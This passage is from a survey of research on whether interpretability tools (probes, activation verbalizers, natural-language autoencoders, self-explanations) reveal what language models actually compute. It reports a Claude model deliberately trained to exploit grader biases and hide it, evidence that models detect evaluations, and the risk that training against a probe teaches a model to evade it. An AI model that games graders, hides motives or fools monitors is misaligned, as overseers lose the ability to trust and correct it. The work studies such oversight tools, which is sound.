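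Shalev Merin fixed most of the criteria in advance. The model counts as using a value if replacing it changes the answer at least 10 percentage points more often than replacing a random part does. It counts as not using the value only if the uncertainty range for that difference stays below 2 points. Results in between are "unclear", and a test that fails on a known case doesn't count either way. An early version of the addition-and-subtraction test failed on a value the model was about to write down, so Shalev Merin replaced the test. Without the known-case check, that failure would have looked like evidence that the model had computed nothing.

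The clearest result comes from questions that name a city and ask for the capital of its country. Qwen 2.5 7B has to identify the country but never writes it. Replacing the country information at the city's name with another country's changed the answer to that other country's capital in 79% of pairs. At the last token of the prompt, the country could be read with 92–100% accuracy from the twelfth layer on, but replacing it there never changed the answer. Replacing the whole state at that token, in layers up to the twentieth, had no effect either. A probe would have done about equally well in both places, and only the replacement showed where the model used the information.

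The same tests gave a less definite result on two-step arithmetic. When Qwen answered directly, a probe at the end of the prompt could read the intermediate result up to 58% of the time. Shalev Merin took everything the model had stored at the five positions between the equation for that result and the token just before the answer, and replaced it with what the model had stored for a paired prompt. The final answer changed in the way expected if those positions held the intermediate result in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs, compared with 88–90% when the replacement was at one of the original numbers. In pairs with different final answers, the answer changed to the other prompt's answer 8% of the time, which counts as unclear under the test's rules. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the tests couldn't establish whether it had held the intermediate result beforehand.

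### Training a model against the probe

A final-answer probe is a riskier measure once researchers use it to train the model. Parekh and Goyal (2026) did this in *Drop the Act* to reduce unnecessary reasoning, and they point out the resulting circularity.

The researchers made a model answer at every step of its reasoning and labeled each step after the first correct answer as performative. They trained a probe to predict these labels from the model's activations, then froze both the probe and a copy of the model. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained generated eight responses to each problem. The researchers ran each response through the frozen copy and used the probe to score the copy's activations. Responses with high scores earned no reward, even if they were correct.

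The main result uses the same probe. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it flagged 26.7% of responses after ordinary training and 7.6% after training with the filter, or about 35 and 10 of the 131 test responses. That training rewarded low scores on this probe, so some drop was likely whether or not the reasoning had improved. The activations also come from the frozen copy, so the score depends only on the text and can't directly show when the trained model settled on its answer.

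Parekh and Goyal therefore added outside checks. GPT-4.1 judged 100 responses from each version without seeing any probe scores, and the share it rated faithful rose from 0.49 to 0.73. This is good evidence that the text changed in a way another reader could notice. A second judge compared pairs of responses and chose the one with more padding for its length. Its choices don't match the probe's scores very well:

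| Task | Flagged after ordinary training | Flagged after filtered training | Pairs where the ordinary version had more padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.006 | 0.000 | 71% |
| ToolUse | 0.527 | 0.468 | 72% |
| MMLU-Redux | 0.016 | 0.008 | 58% |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.267 | 0.076 | 57% |

The judge and the probe seem to measure different things. On GSM8K, the probe flagged only three of 500 responses after ordinary training, yet the judge found a clear difference in padding. On LiveCodeBench, the probe's score fell most, but the judge's preference was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

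The third check tested the old probe against fresh forced-answer labels for LiveCodeBench responses. The probe's AUC was 1.000 before, during and after training, which suggests that the model hadn't learned to fool it. The perfect score is surprising, since the same probe had scored 0.928 on held-out data from before training. AUC also measures only how well the probe ranks responses. Reporting how much text followed the first correct forced answer before and after training would be a more direct check.

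The fresh labels also use the original definition, which counts a response as having no performative steps if it never yields a correct forced answer. A model could therefore improve its score by solving fewer problems. After ordinary training, about 33% of the LiveCodeBench responses in the top third by score were correct, compared with about 9% in the bottom third.

Accuracy fell in the final LiveCodeBench comparison. When each model always chose its most likely next token, the filtered version solved 24 problems (0.183 of the total) and the ordinary version solved 28 (0.214). The main table instead reports the best accuracy reached during training with randomly sampled answers, which rose from 0.30 to 0.37. A difference of four problems could easily be chance, especially with one training run per version, and it is too small to account for 25 fewer flagged responses. Comparing only correct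 responses would settle whether lower accuracy explains any of that drop. Parekh and Goyal did this for GSM8K and MMLU-Redux and found the same improvement, but the probe had flagged fewer than 2% of responses on those tasks to begin with.

The evidence supports their claim that the filtered model writes less padding. They also suggest that its chain of thought more closely reflects the computation behind the answer, but these checks can't establish that. A model could settle on the right answer before writing, then give one short, invented reason for it. Its output would contain no performative steps under their definition and could satisfy a judge looking for padding.

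## Do verbal readings of a model's activations say more than its prompt does?

A probe reports one property that researchers chose in advance, whereas a verbalizer writes whole sentences and can report things nobody thought to look for. But a correct report may not reveal anything the target model worked out. The activations may just contain the prompt in a recoverable form, and the verbalizer may answer from its own knowledge, since it learned from much the same text as the target.

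### How verbalizers work

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, need no training. In the Australian example, researchers would run the target model on the question and copy its activation at the last token. They would then give a second copy of the model a prompt such as "The name of the city is", replace a placeholder's activation in that prompt with the copied one, and let the model continue the text.

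LatentQA adds training on conversations in which an assistant follows a system prompt (standing instructions such as "talk like a pirate"). The verbalizer receives activations from a conversation and learns to answer questions whose answers the instructions determine, such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples. Their oracles also answer yes-or-no questions about a text and predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded ones. They add the target's activation $v$ to the placeholder's activation $h$, after scaling it to the same size:

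$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Natural-language autoencoders need no questions or answer key. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the verbalizer writes a description of an activation $h$, and a second model, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a guess $\hat h$. Training rewards the verbalizer when the guess is close. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

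$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions are readable because the verbalizer and reconstructor were first trained on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. It was given passages of text, without their activations, and summarized what a language model reading them must be "thinking about". This first stage of training typically brought the score to 0.3–0.4.

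Each method has its own reference and its own shortcut:

| Method | Reference | How it could succeed without reading what the target worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, SelfIE | Known facts about something in the prompt | Recover its name and recall the fact |
| LatentQA | Answers settled by the system prompt | Recover the instructions, or infer them from the conversation |
| Activation oracles | The same, plus text labels and neighbouring words | Recover the nearby text and judge it afresh |
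| Natural-language autoencoders | The activation itself | Copy out the prompt, or use any wording the reconstructor can decode |

### Answering from the prompt alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested the first two methods on questions that earlier studies had used to evaluate them. The questions covered countries' currencies, the origins of foods, athletes' sports and positions, the makers of products and the constellations that stars belong to. The target and the verbalizer were versions of the same model. For a baseline without access to the target's internals, they gave that model the prompt and the question as ordinary text.

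| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer tuned on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Prompt only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did badly even though it produced one answer for each layer of the verbalizer and got credit if any of them was right.

The tuned verbalizer never had access to the prompt, so it must have extracted some information from the activations. But if it extracted only the words "United States", it could have produced "dollar" from its own training.

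To test this, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from layer 15 activations, then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama. Its average accuracy over the six kinds of question was again 0.64. When only one token's activation was used, the best reconstructions gave an average accuracy of about 0.3. Patchscopes scored about 0.1 when limited to one source layer and one attempt. These results show that the shortcut is available on these questions, but not that the verbalizers use it.

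### When the two models know different facts

A better test needs questions that nobody could answer from the prompt. Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people, then gave them prompts containing only a person's name. The verbalizer had to read the person's country, favourite food and four other attributes from the activations.

In one version, the attributes fitted the names, so a Spanish-sounding name might come with a Spanish-speaking country. The tuned verbalizer identified the country 72% of the time, and the prompt-only baseline did so 36% of the time. However, a name that hints at the answer helps a verbalizer guess. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, the verbalizer's score fell to 3% and the baseline's to 2%. With invented countries and foods, every method scored zero on every attribute.

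In the shuffled version, the verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned. Its wrong answers were apparently guesses from the names.

Li and colleagues then taught the verbalizer the invented facts as well. The tuned verbalizer's accuracy across the six attributes averaged 24% (range 15% to 33%) when the target also knew the facts, and 27% (range 12% to 45%) when the target had never learned them. The comparison is rough because the test with the target that knew the facts used only held-out people. Still, if the verbalizer had been reading the target's knowledge, it should have scored lower when the target didn't know the facts.

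The activations may have held little information about the facts, though. A probe trained on the informed target's activations averaged only 25% accuracy, and guessing would give at least 10% because each attribute had at most ten possible values. This could explain why a verbalizer missed the facts, but not why it gave information that the target lacked.

### Secrets that appear nowhere in the prompt

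Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their more broadly trained oracles, using their own version of the data. On three open models, the oracles averaged about 14%, compared with about 5% for untrained verbalizers. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles had not been trained on the facts or on activations from a model that had been. Training might still have made them better at guessing popular foods and sports, so a stricter control would give the same oracles activations from the original models.

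Their evidence from a word game is harder to attribute to the prompt. Other researchers had trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The prompts didn't contain the word, so someone reading only the prompts would have had to guess it. The oracle also had no information about which version had which word. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

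Another of their tasks is less convincing because the prompt contained the secret, an instruction written in base64. Anyone who can decode base64, a standard way of encoding text, could read it there. The oracle scored 59% on this task, and the best earlier internal method scored 52%.

The blog post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested oracles on models without implanted secrets. Its most direct experiment used 54 short passages, such as "That means we only need to", which Qwen 3 32B had written both for a complete maths problem and for one that lacked necessary information. The model's state differed between the two versions even though the words were identical. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing.

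The same post reports a problem with knowledge that the oracle shares with Qwen, the model it reads. Qwen has learned facts about politically sensitive events in China that it refuses to discuss, and its oracle could reveal them. But on some prompts the oracle revealed more when it received no activations, apparently because training it to answer questions had weakened its own censorship.

The oracle did detect some things that the text didn't show. When the experimenters nudged Qwen's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected a change, but a language model reading Qwen's output did not. So oracles can sometimes read a model's state, although a correct answer about an ordinary passage is weak evidence that they have. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) also gives recovery of the input as a reason these tools are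 hard to evaluate. Its changes to the training made the oracles easier to use but only marginally more capable.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic tested their autoencoder on a harder case, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had learned from documents about a fictional Oxford study that the automated graders used in training share certain biases, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. The researchers trained the autoencoder on general text that didn't include the documents, but its descriptions still referred to the graders' biases and sometimes named the study. Automated auditors that used the descriptions could find the hidden motive without searching the training data.

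However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained the fictional study. It might have produced a description of the study whatever activations it received. Giving it activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would test this. The difference may not matter to an auditor, since the information comes from the target model either way. But a description drawn from the verbalizer's own weights is no evidence that the target's activations represented the study when it added chocolate to a recipe.

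### Does rebuilding the activation show that the description is true?

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* gives a practical reason for scoring descriptions by reconstruction: nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description directly. Reconstruction is scored against the activation rather than the model's output, so a verbalizer can't get a perfect score by predicting the answer. But *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the verbalizer also learned to maximize reconstruction.

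Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation without being true of it. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the model suspects a test" whenever the prompt is a multiple-choice question. The reconstructor can learn to turn that sentence into a typical multiple-choice activation, so the pair will score well even if the description is false.

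Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the verbalizer's wording contained a hidden code. They paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a hidden code. This check wouldn't detect the false sentence about a test, because a French translation of it is equally false and equally useful to the reconstructor.

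Claims about the text the target model had read can be checked against that text. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed about the same as reconstruction improved. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Nobody knows whether the same holds for claims about the model's thoughts.

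In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that longer training could make descriptions less useful. One of their tests measured whether descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations named a plausible method for a maths problem, and another measured whether they revealed when a book was written. Scores on both tests rose early in training, then fell while reconstruction kept improving.

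They also compared descriptions with the text itself. Qwen3-8B was better at judging a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language from the descriptions than from the original text, for almost every wording of the question. The descriptions therefore contained something that Qwen couldn't report when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the information wasn't privileged. The comparison also favoured the descriptions, because the verbalizer had been through a long training and the Qwen that read the text had not. (On a different question, whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour, Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several such tools added nothing to reading the transcript.)

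Interventions provide some independent evidence. In one experiment, a system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of this kind.

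They conclude that the description captured what the model believed about its situation. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, that the added vector worked much like a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. The experiment mainly tests the reconstructor. If the reconstructor can turn "even numbers are penalized" into an effective vector, adding that vector may change the answer even if the original description was wrong.

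The evidence on whether models suspect they are being tested has a similar gap. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned a test more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often when researchers made the prompts more realistic. Steering the model towards or away from this suspicion also changed the rate in the expected direction. In seven evaluations, the descriptions mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts, although the model never did so in its own text. Something in the activations evidently differs between evaluations and real use, but Šekrst and Geld point out that it could be a representation of the prompt's artificial style, which would respond to the same manipulations.

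The most convincing case relied on evidence from outside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the descriptions referred to that language well before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. A person who saw only the Russian answers might have suspected the same thing. But checking the training data could have disproved the hypothesis, whereas a good reconstruction score could not have.

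### Do models know themselves better than other models do?

If verbalizers work best when they resemble the target, the target might be its own best interpreter. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this idea by training one model to predict its own behaviour and training a second model on the same information about the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, so it must have used something that the shared training data didn't supply.

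The model's own output is a fair reference here because the claim is about behaviour. But a model could predict its own output better than another model does for several reasons. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models may differ in how well they predict a given output because their training data or learning tendencies differ, even if neither introspects. A model could also predict its answer by silently working it out and then describing the result, a possibility that Binder and colleagues acknowledged, as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). Such a model would have privileged access to its answer but possibly no access to the process that produced it.

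Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, went beyond outputs. They trained several models to describe what internal features of Llama 3.1 8B respond to, then tested them on whole activations, which they hadn't been trained on. The score is the correlation, times 100, between the activity that a description predicts and the real activity:

| Model writing the descriptions | Score |
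|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after learning to convert the target's activations | 33.8 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 38.9 |

The target beat the larger and more capable 70B model, which Li, Guo and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier related model, did almost as well. All the models received the target's activations as input, so none had exclusive access to them. The advantage seems to come from representing information in a similar way to the target, which also explains why the 70B model improved so much once it learned to convert the activations.

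Li, Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when models had to predict how the target's answer would change after someone swapped an activation or deleted a hint from the prompt. The correct answers for these tasks come from experiments on the target, so a prediction can't score well just by being plausible. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a related advantage in models without special training. The models' explanations of their own answers helped observers predict their behaviour more than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answers did.

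Singh and colleagues set a higher standard. They argue that a test shows introspection in a strong sense only if it requires information that isn't in the input and the model represents its own internal states rather than merely responding to them. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule's reports could be reliable even though it doesn't represent those activations as its own states.

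Several published tests don't even show that a model's reports draw on more than its input. In one, experimenters sorted sentences into two groups by a model's activations, showed the model some sentences with their group labels, and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, apparently by reading its own activations. But Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did as well or better using only the word representations from before the first layer. When they based the groups on a direction in the activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the larger group. This drop is weaker evidence than the classifiers' success, because an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from a few examples even if the model has access to it.

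Singh and colleagues also re-examined a 2025 experiment in which Claude models sometimes detected that researchers had added a concept to their activations. The prompt doesn't reveal the change, so the model needs internal information to detect it. But it may detect only that something is unusual. The researchers therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept.

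Singh and colleagues couldn't test the original Claude model, but they reproduced the earlier result with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B. Both models also frequently reported an injected thought when only the prompt had changed. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models still couldn't tell the two cases apart. Singh and colleagues think training could probably teach models the distinction, and they don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection.

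Accurate interpretations may not require introspection in this strong sense. The rule that reports oversized activations would be a useful monitor even though it represents nothing about itself. A more practical fault in the models' reports was that the injected thought they named as a cause was often not there.

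## Does predicting behaviour on changed inputs break the circle?

Another way to judge an interpretation is to test whether it helps someone predict the model's output on a new input. This test doesn't require knowing what happens inside the model, and the model's output is the right thing to score against because it is what the person is predicting. However, it is hard to tell how much the interpretation contributed to a correct prediction.

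### Predicting an answer nobody has seen

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the test to language models' written explanations of their own answers. They define "counterfactual simulatability" as how well an explanation lets people predict the model's answers to changed questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader.

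The test has four steps. The model answers a question and explains its answer. Language models then write related questions that the explanation seems to settle. (Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for this, the same two models whose explanations they were testing.) Human observers read the explanation and infer what the model would answer to each one, discarding any question the explanation doesn't settle. Finally, the researchers put the remaining questions $C^*$ to the model and calculate

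$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o(x')]$$

where $h(x')$ is the observer's prediction, $o(x')$ is the model's answer, and $\mathbf{1}$ counts a match as 1 and a mismatch as 0.

GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and bacon is pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find. The facts in the explanation were correct, but they misled the reader about how the model would answer. Across many such yes-or-no questions, precision, or how often the model's answer matched what its explanation led readers to expect, was 77–84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how convincing people found the explanations, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against using human judgment to measure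 faithfulness.

The model's output on a changed input is a fair reference because the model hasn't answered the new question when it writes the explanation, so the explanation can't just repeat that answer. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier studies allowed this repetition because they asked observers to predict the same answer that the explanation was about. A wrong explanation can also fail this test. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%. But these explanations were easy to catch because they argued for the opposite answer. The comparison doesn't show how often a more plausible wrong explanation would pass, such as one that gives the model's own answer but the wrong reason for it.

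Even perfect predictions support a claim about behaviour more strongly than a claim about process. In the Australian example, deleting the friend's remark couldn't show whether the model had copied "Sydney" or deferred to the friend, but more varied inputs might. If the friend suggests Paris, a model that copies will answer "Paris", while one that compares the suggestion with what it learned in training may not. But no set of inputs can distinguish two processes that always give the same answers, like the sorting algorithms discussed at the start.

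### How a useless explanation can score well

Observers may be able to guess the model's answer without the explanation. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well their observers would have done without it. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If the new questions were equally hard, an observer who ignored the explanations and always gave the right answer might match the models' answers about 76% of the time, compared with the average precision of 80%.

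Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, measured this kind of guessing by using language models as observers to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifiers were wrong on half the test examples, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score only 50%. Observers given only the task and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have predicted at least 40% of the classifiers' mistakes on those datasets. Adding explanations produced small gains for three of the four observers.

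The content of the explanations sometimes made no difference to observers' average scores. In one test, the classifier labelled biographies as those of dentists, physicians or surgeons. One method described the concept behind "dentist" with terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another gave "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against "dentist". Observers averaged 0.712 with both methods.

An explanation can also give away the new answer. To prevent guessing, earlier researchers had replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that observers had to learn from the explanations what each label meant. Poché and colleagues added a fake explanation that only linked each label to its class name, for example "Class_0" to "surgeon", and contained nothing about how the classifier worked. It beat every real method they compared it with, because observers could now do the classification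 themselves.

An explanation can legitimately state what the model would answer on the changed input. If a model explains its answer "Sydney" by writing that it would have answered "Canberra" without the friend's remark, it has made a claim about its behaviour that may be right. But the observer needs only that sentence to pass the test, so a pass is no evidence for the rest of the explanation.

Researchers may choose changed inputs that suit the explanation. Chen and colleagues generated their questions from the explanation and dropped those whose answers couldn't be inferred from it, so a narrow explanation was tested only on a narrow set of questions. They therefore also measured generality, which is one minus the average similarity between the remaining questions. Generality didn't correlate with precision.

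Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared seven ways of changing a question, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a background fact. Explanations raised accuracy by about 0.31 on average when a weaker language model acted as the observer, and by about 0.15 when a stronger one did. The changes that produced the largest gains also differed between the two observers.

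Hong and Roth then ran the test with 28 people. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 6, depending on how the question had changed. Testing only the most favourable type of change would have tripled the reported gain.

### Explanations that did help

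*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids two of these leaks. It measures how well observers predict without the explanation, and it takes the changed inputs from existing data instead of writing them to fit the explanation. Most of its questions ask for a yes-or-no judgment about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. The changed input is usually another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features. Five language models act as observers. They always see the original question and answer, and they predict the new answer once with the explanation and once without it. The score is

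$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. For Qwen 3 32B, explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, so the score is about 0.36.

Explanations helped for all 18 models tested, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. The two strongest observers improved by about 5 percentage points, and the other three by 11 or 12. On moral dilemmas, the average score was only 0.06, and explanations from some models made predictions worse.

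Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the observers. When the model's answer stayed the same on the new input, observers wrongly predicted a change 17–39% of the time without an explanation and 12–20% of the time with one. Almost any sensible explanation might have this effect by making the original answer seem well supported.

The paper tests this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The observers still gained, though slightly less:

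| Model family | Score with the model's own explanation | Score with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The paper presents the difference, 1.7 to 4.3 points, as evidence that models have privileged access to how they decide. But the borrowed explanations achieved 88–95% of the original score, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply. Only the small remainder can be evidence of privileged access.

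Some explanations also suggested the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. In the paper, an explanation counts as "highly misleading" if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it, which happened in roughly 5–15% of cases. That figure may include cases the observers would have got wrong without the explanation.

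### Training on hints and on ordinary questions

If explanations help observers only a little, training might improve them. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models when an observer could use their chains of thought to predict their answers to a changed question. In one version, the change removed a hint planted in the original question. In the other, a language model wrote a related question, for example by replacing "most" with "least".

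The headline gains were 35 points with planted hints and 2 points with the related questions. These figures use different measures, so they exaggerate the contrast. For hints, Hase and Potts used

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1-\text{FPR})}$$

where TPR is the share of influential hints that the observer detects and FPR is the share of harmless hints that the observer wrongly considers influential. For the related questions, they used ordinary accuracy. Suppose hints change 20% of a model's answers, the false positive rate stays at 3%, and training raises detection from 10% to 60%. G-mean rises by 45 points, from 0.31 to 0.76, but accuracy rises by only 10 points, from 80% to 90%.

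The two settings still differed. With planted hints, an observer who saw only the model's answers did about equally well before and after training, so the gain came from the reasoning text. With related questions, such an observer's performance stayed about the same on only two of the four main datasets, where the advantage from reading the text grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and to 3 on the other. On the remaining two, the model's answers became easier to predict even without the text.

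The way Hase and Potts made their training examples may explain much of this. When a chain of thought misled the observer, they had the model rewrite it. When they had planted a hint, they knew what might be missing and could tell the model to admit the hint's influence. These rewrites succeeded almost every time. Rewrites for related questions, where nobody knew the cause in advance, succeeded at most 70–80% of the time. Training in one setting didn't improve results in the other. Among hints, training worked much better for those that recommended an answer than for those that warned against one.

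### Testing interpretability tools on unexpected behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, wanted test cases whose causes nobody had planted. They built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which works in four steps:

1. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
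2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour in the answers and writes a yes-or-no question for recognizing it.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. After each edit, the target model answers another 30 times, and a separate model uses the same yes-or-no question to count how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only the cases with high scores.

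In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a script that contained the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b". With "upper" and "lower", the error rate was about 57%. The names apparently led Gemma to treat the two numbers as limits.

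Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as the correct answers, rather than the agent's explanations. Each test item claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. They leave out claims that fall in between. With 30 answers before and after the edit, chance alone can easily shift the difference by 13 points, so the gap between the two cutoffs protects the labels from most of this noise. The false claims are also plausible, because the agent had thought those edits worth trying.

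A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some runs, it can use a tool up to five times to examine the target model's activations. The tools are an activation oracle, which answers questions about the activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in words; and a sparse autoencoder, which lists their active features.

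The predictor can read activations but can't change them or edit the prompt. The label is the result of an edit to the prompt, so a predictor that could make edits could obtain the label directly instead of predicting it. Changing the activations could come close to running the same experiment.

None of the tools helped. These are the AUCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
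|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

Results were similar for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool, which made no difference.

The tools' output did change the predictor's answers, reversing 8–16% of them, usually to "this edit will have no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, a video platform, and filled in the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from the settings of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the setting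 would have no effect.

The descriptions often mentioned both the part of the prompt under test and the behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues found explicit statements that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues were common, but adding them to the prediction based on the conversation raised its AUC by only 0.001.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested for privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and also trained each model on the same data about the other. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Li, Guo and colleagues had found that the same two models did predict themselves better when the edit deleted a hint. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this effect may be fragile, or that it may need more training data to appear on a more varied task.

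### Why the results differ

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests explanations that models write, while the main CHIVE experiment tests tools that read activations, so the two results don't directly conflict. But Karvonen and colleagues also gave observers the target models' own explanations of the behaviour CHIVE had found, and these didn't help either. After training on CHIVE's explanations, the models wrote explanations that helped weak observers but misled strong observers with specific predictions that were often wrong.

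One likely reason is that the questions differ. An explanation of a heart disease prediction can list the few features that mattered, and the changed input is another combination of those features. A long conversation has many more parts that might matter, and CHIVE selects unexpected behaviour, so an explanation is less likely to mention the part that a particular edit changes. The results with planted hints fit this pattern, because a hint is a single known cause that a model can learn to report.

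The observer's ability also matters. In the studies by Hong and Roth and in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, stronger observers gained at most about half as much as weaker ones. CHIVE's main predictors were among the strongest models available and could read the whole conversation, so to help, an explanation or a tool had to add something they couldn't work out themselves.

The findings on self-knowledge can also be reconciled. A model may describe its own tendencies slightly better than an untrained outsider, as the exchange of explanations suggests, but no better than an outsider trained on examples of the model's behaviour. Its self-knowledge would then be real but not privileged. Nobody has run both tests on the same models and questions, so this remains a guess.

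### Can checkable cases justify trust in uncheckable ones?

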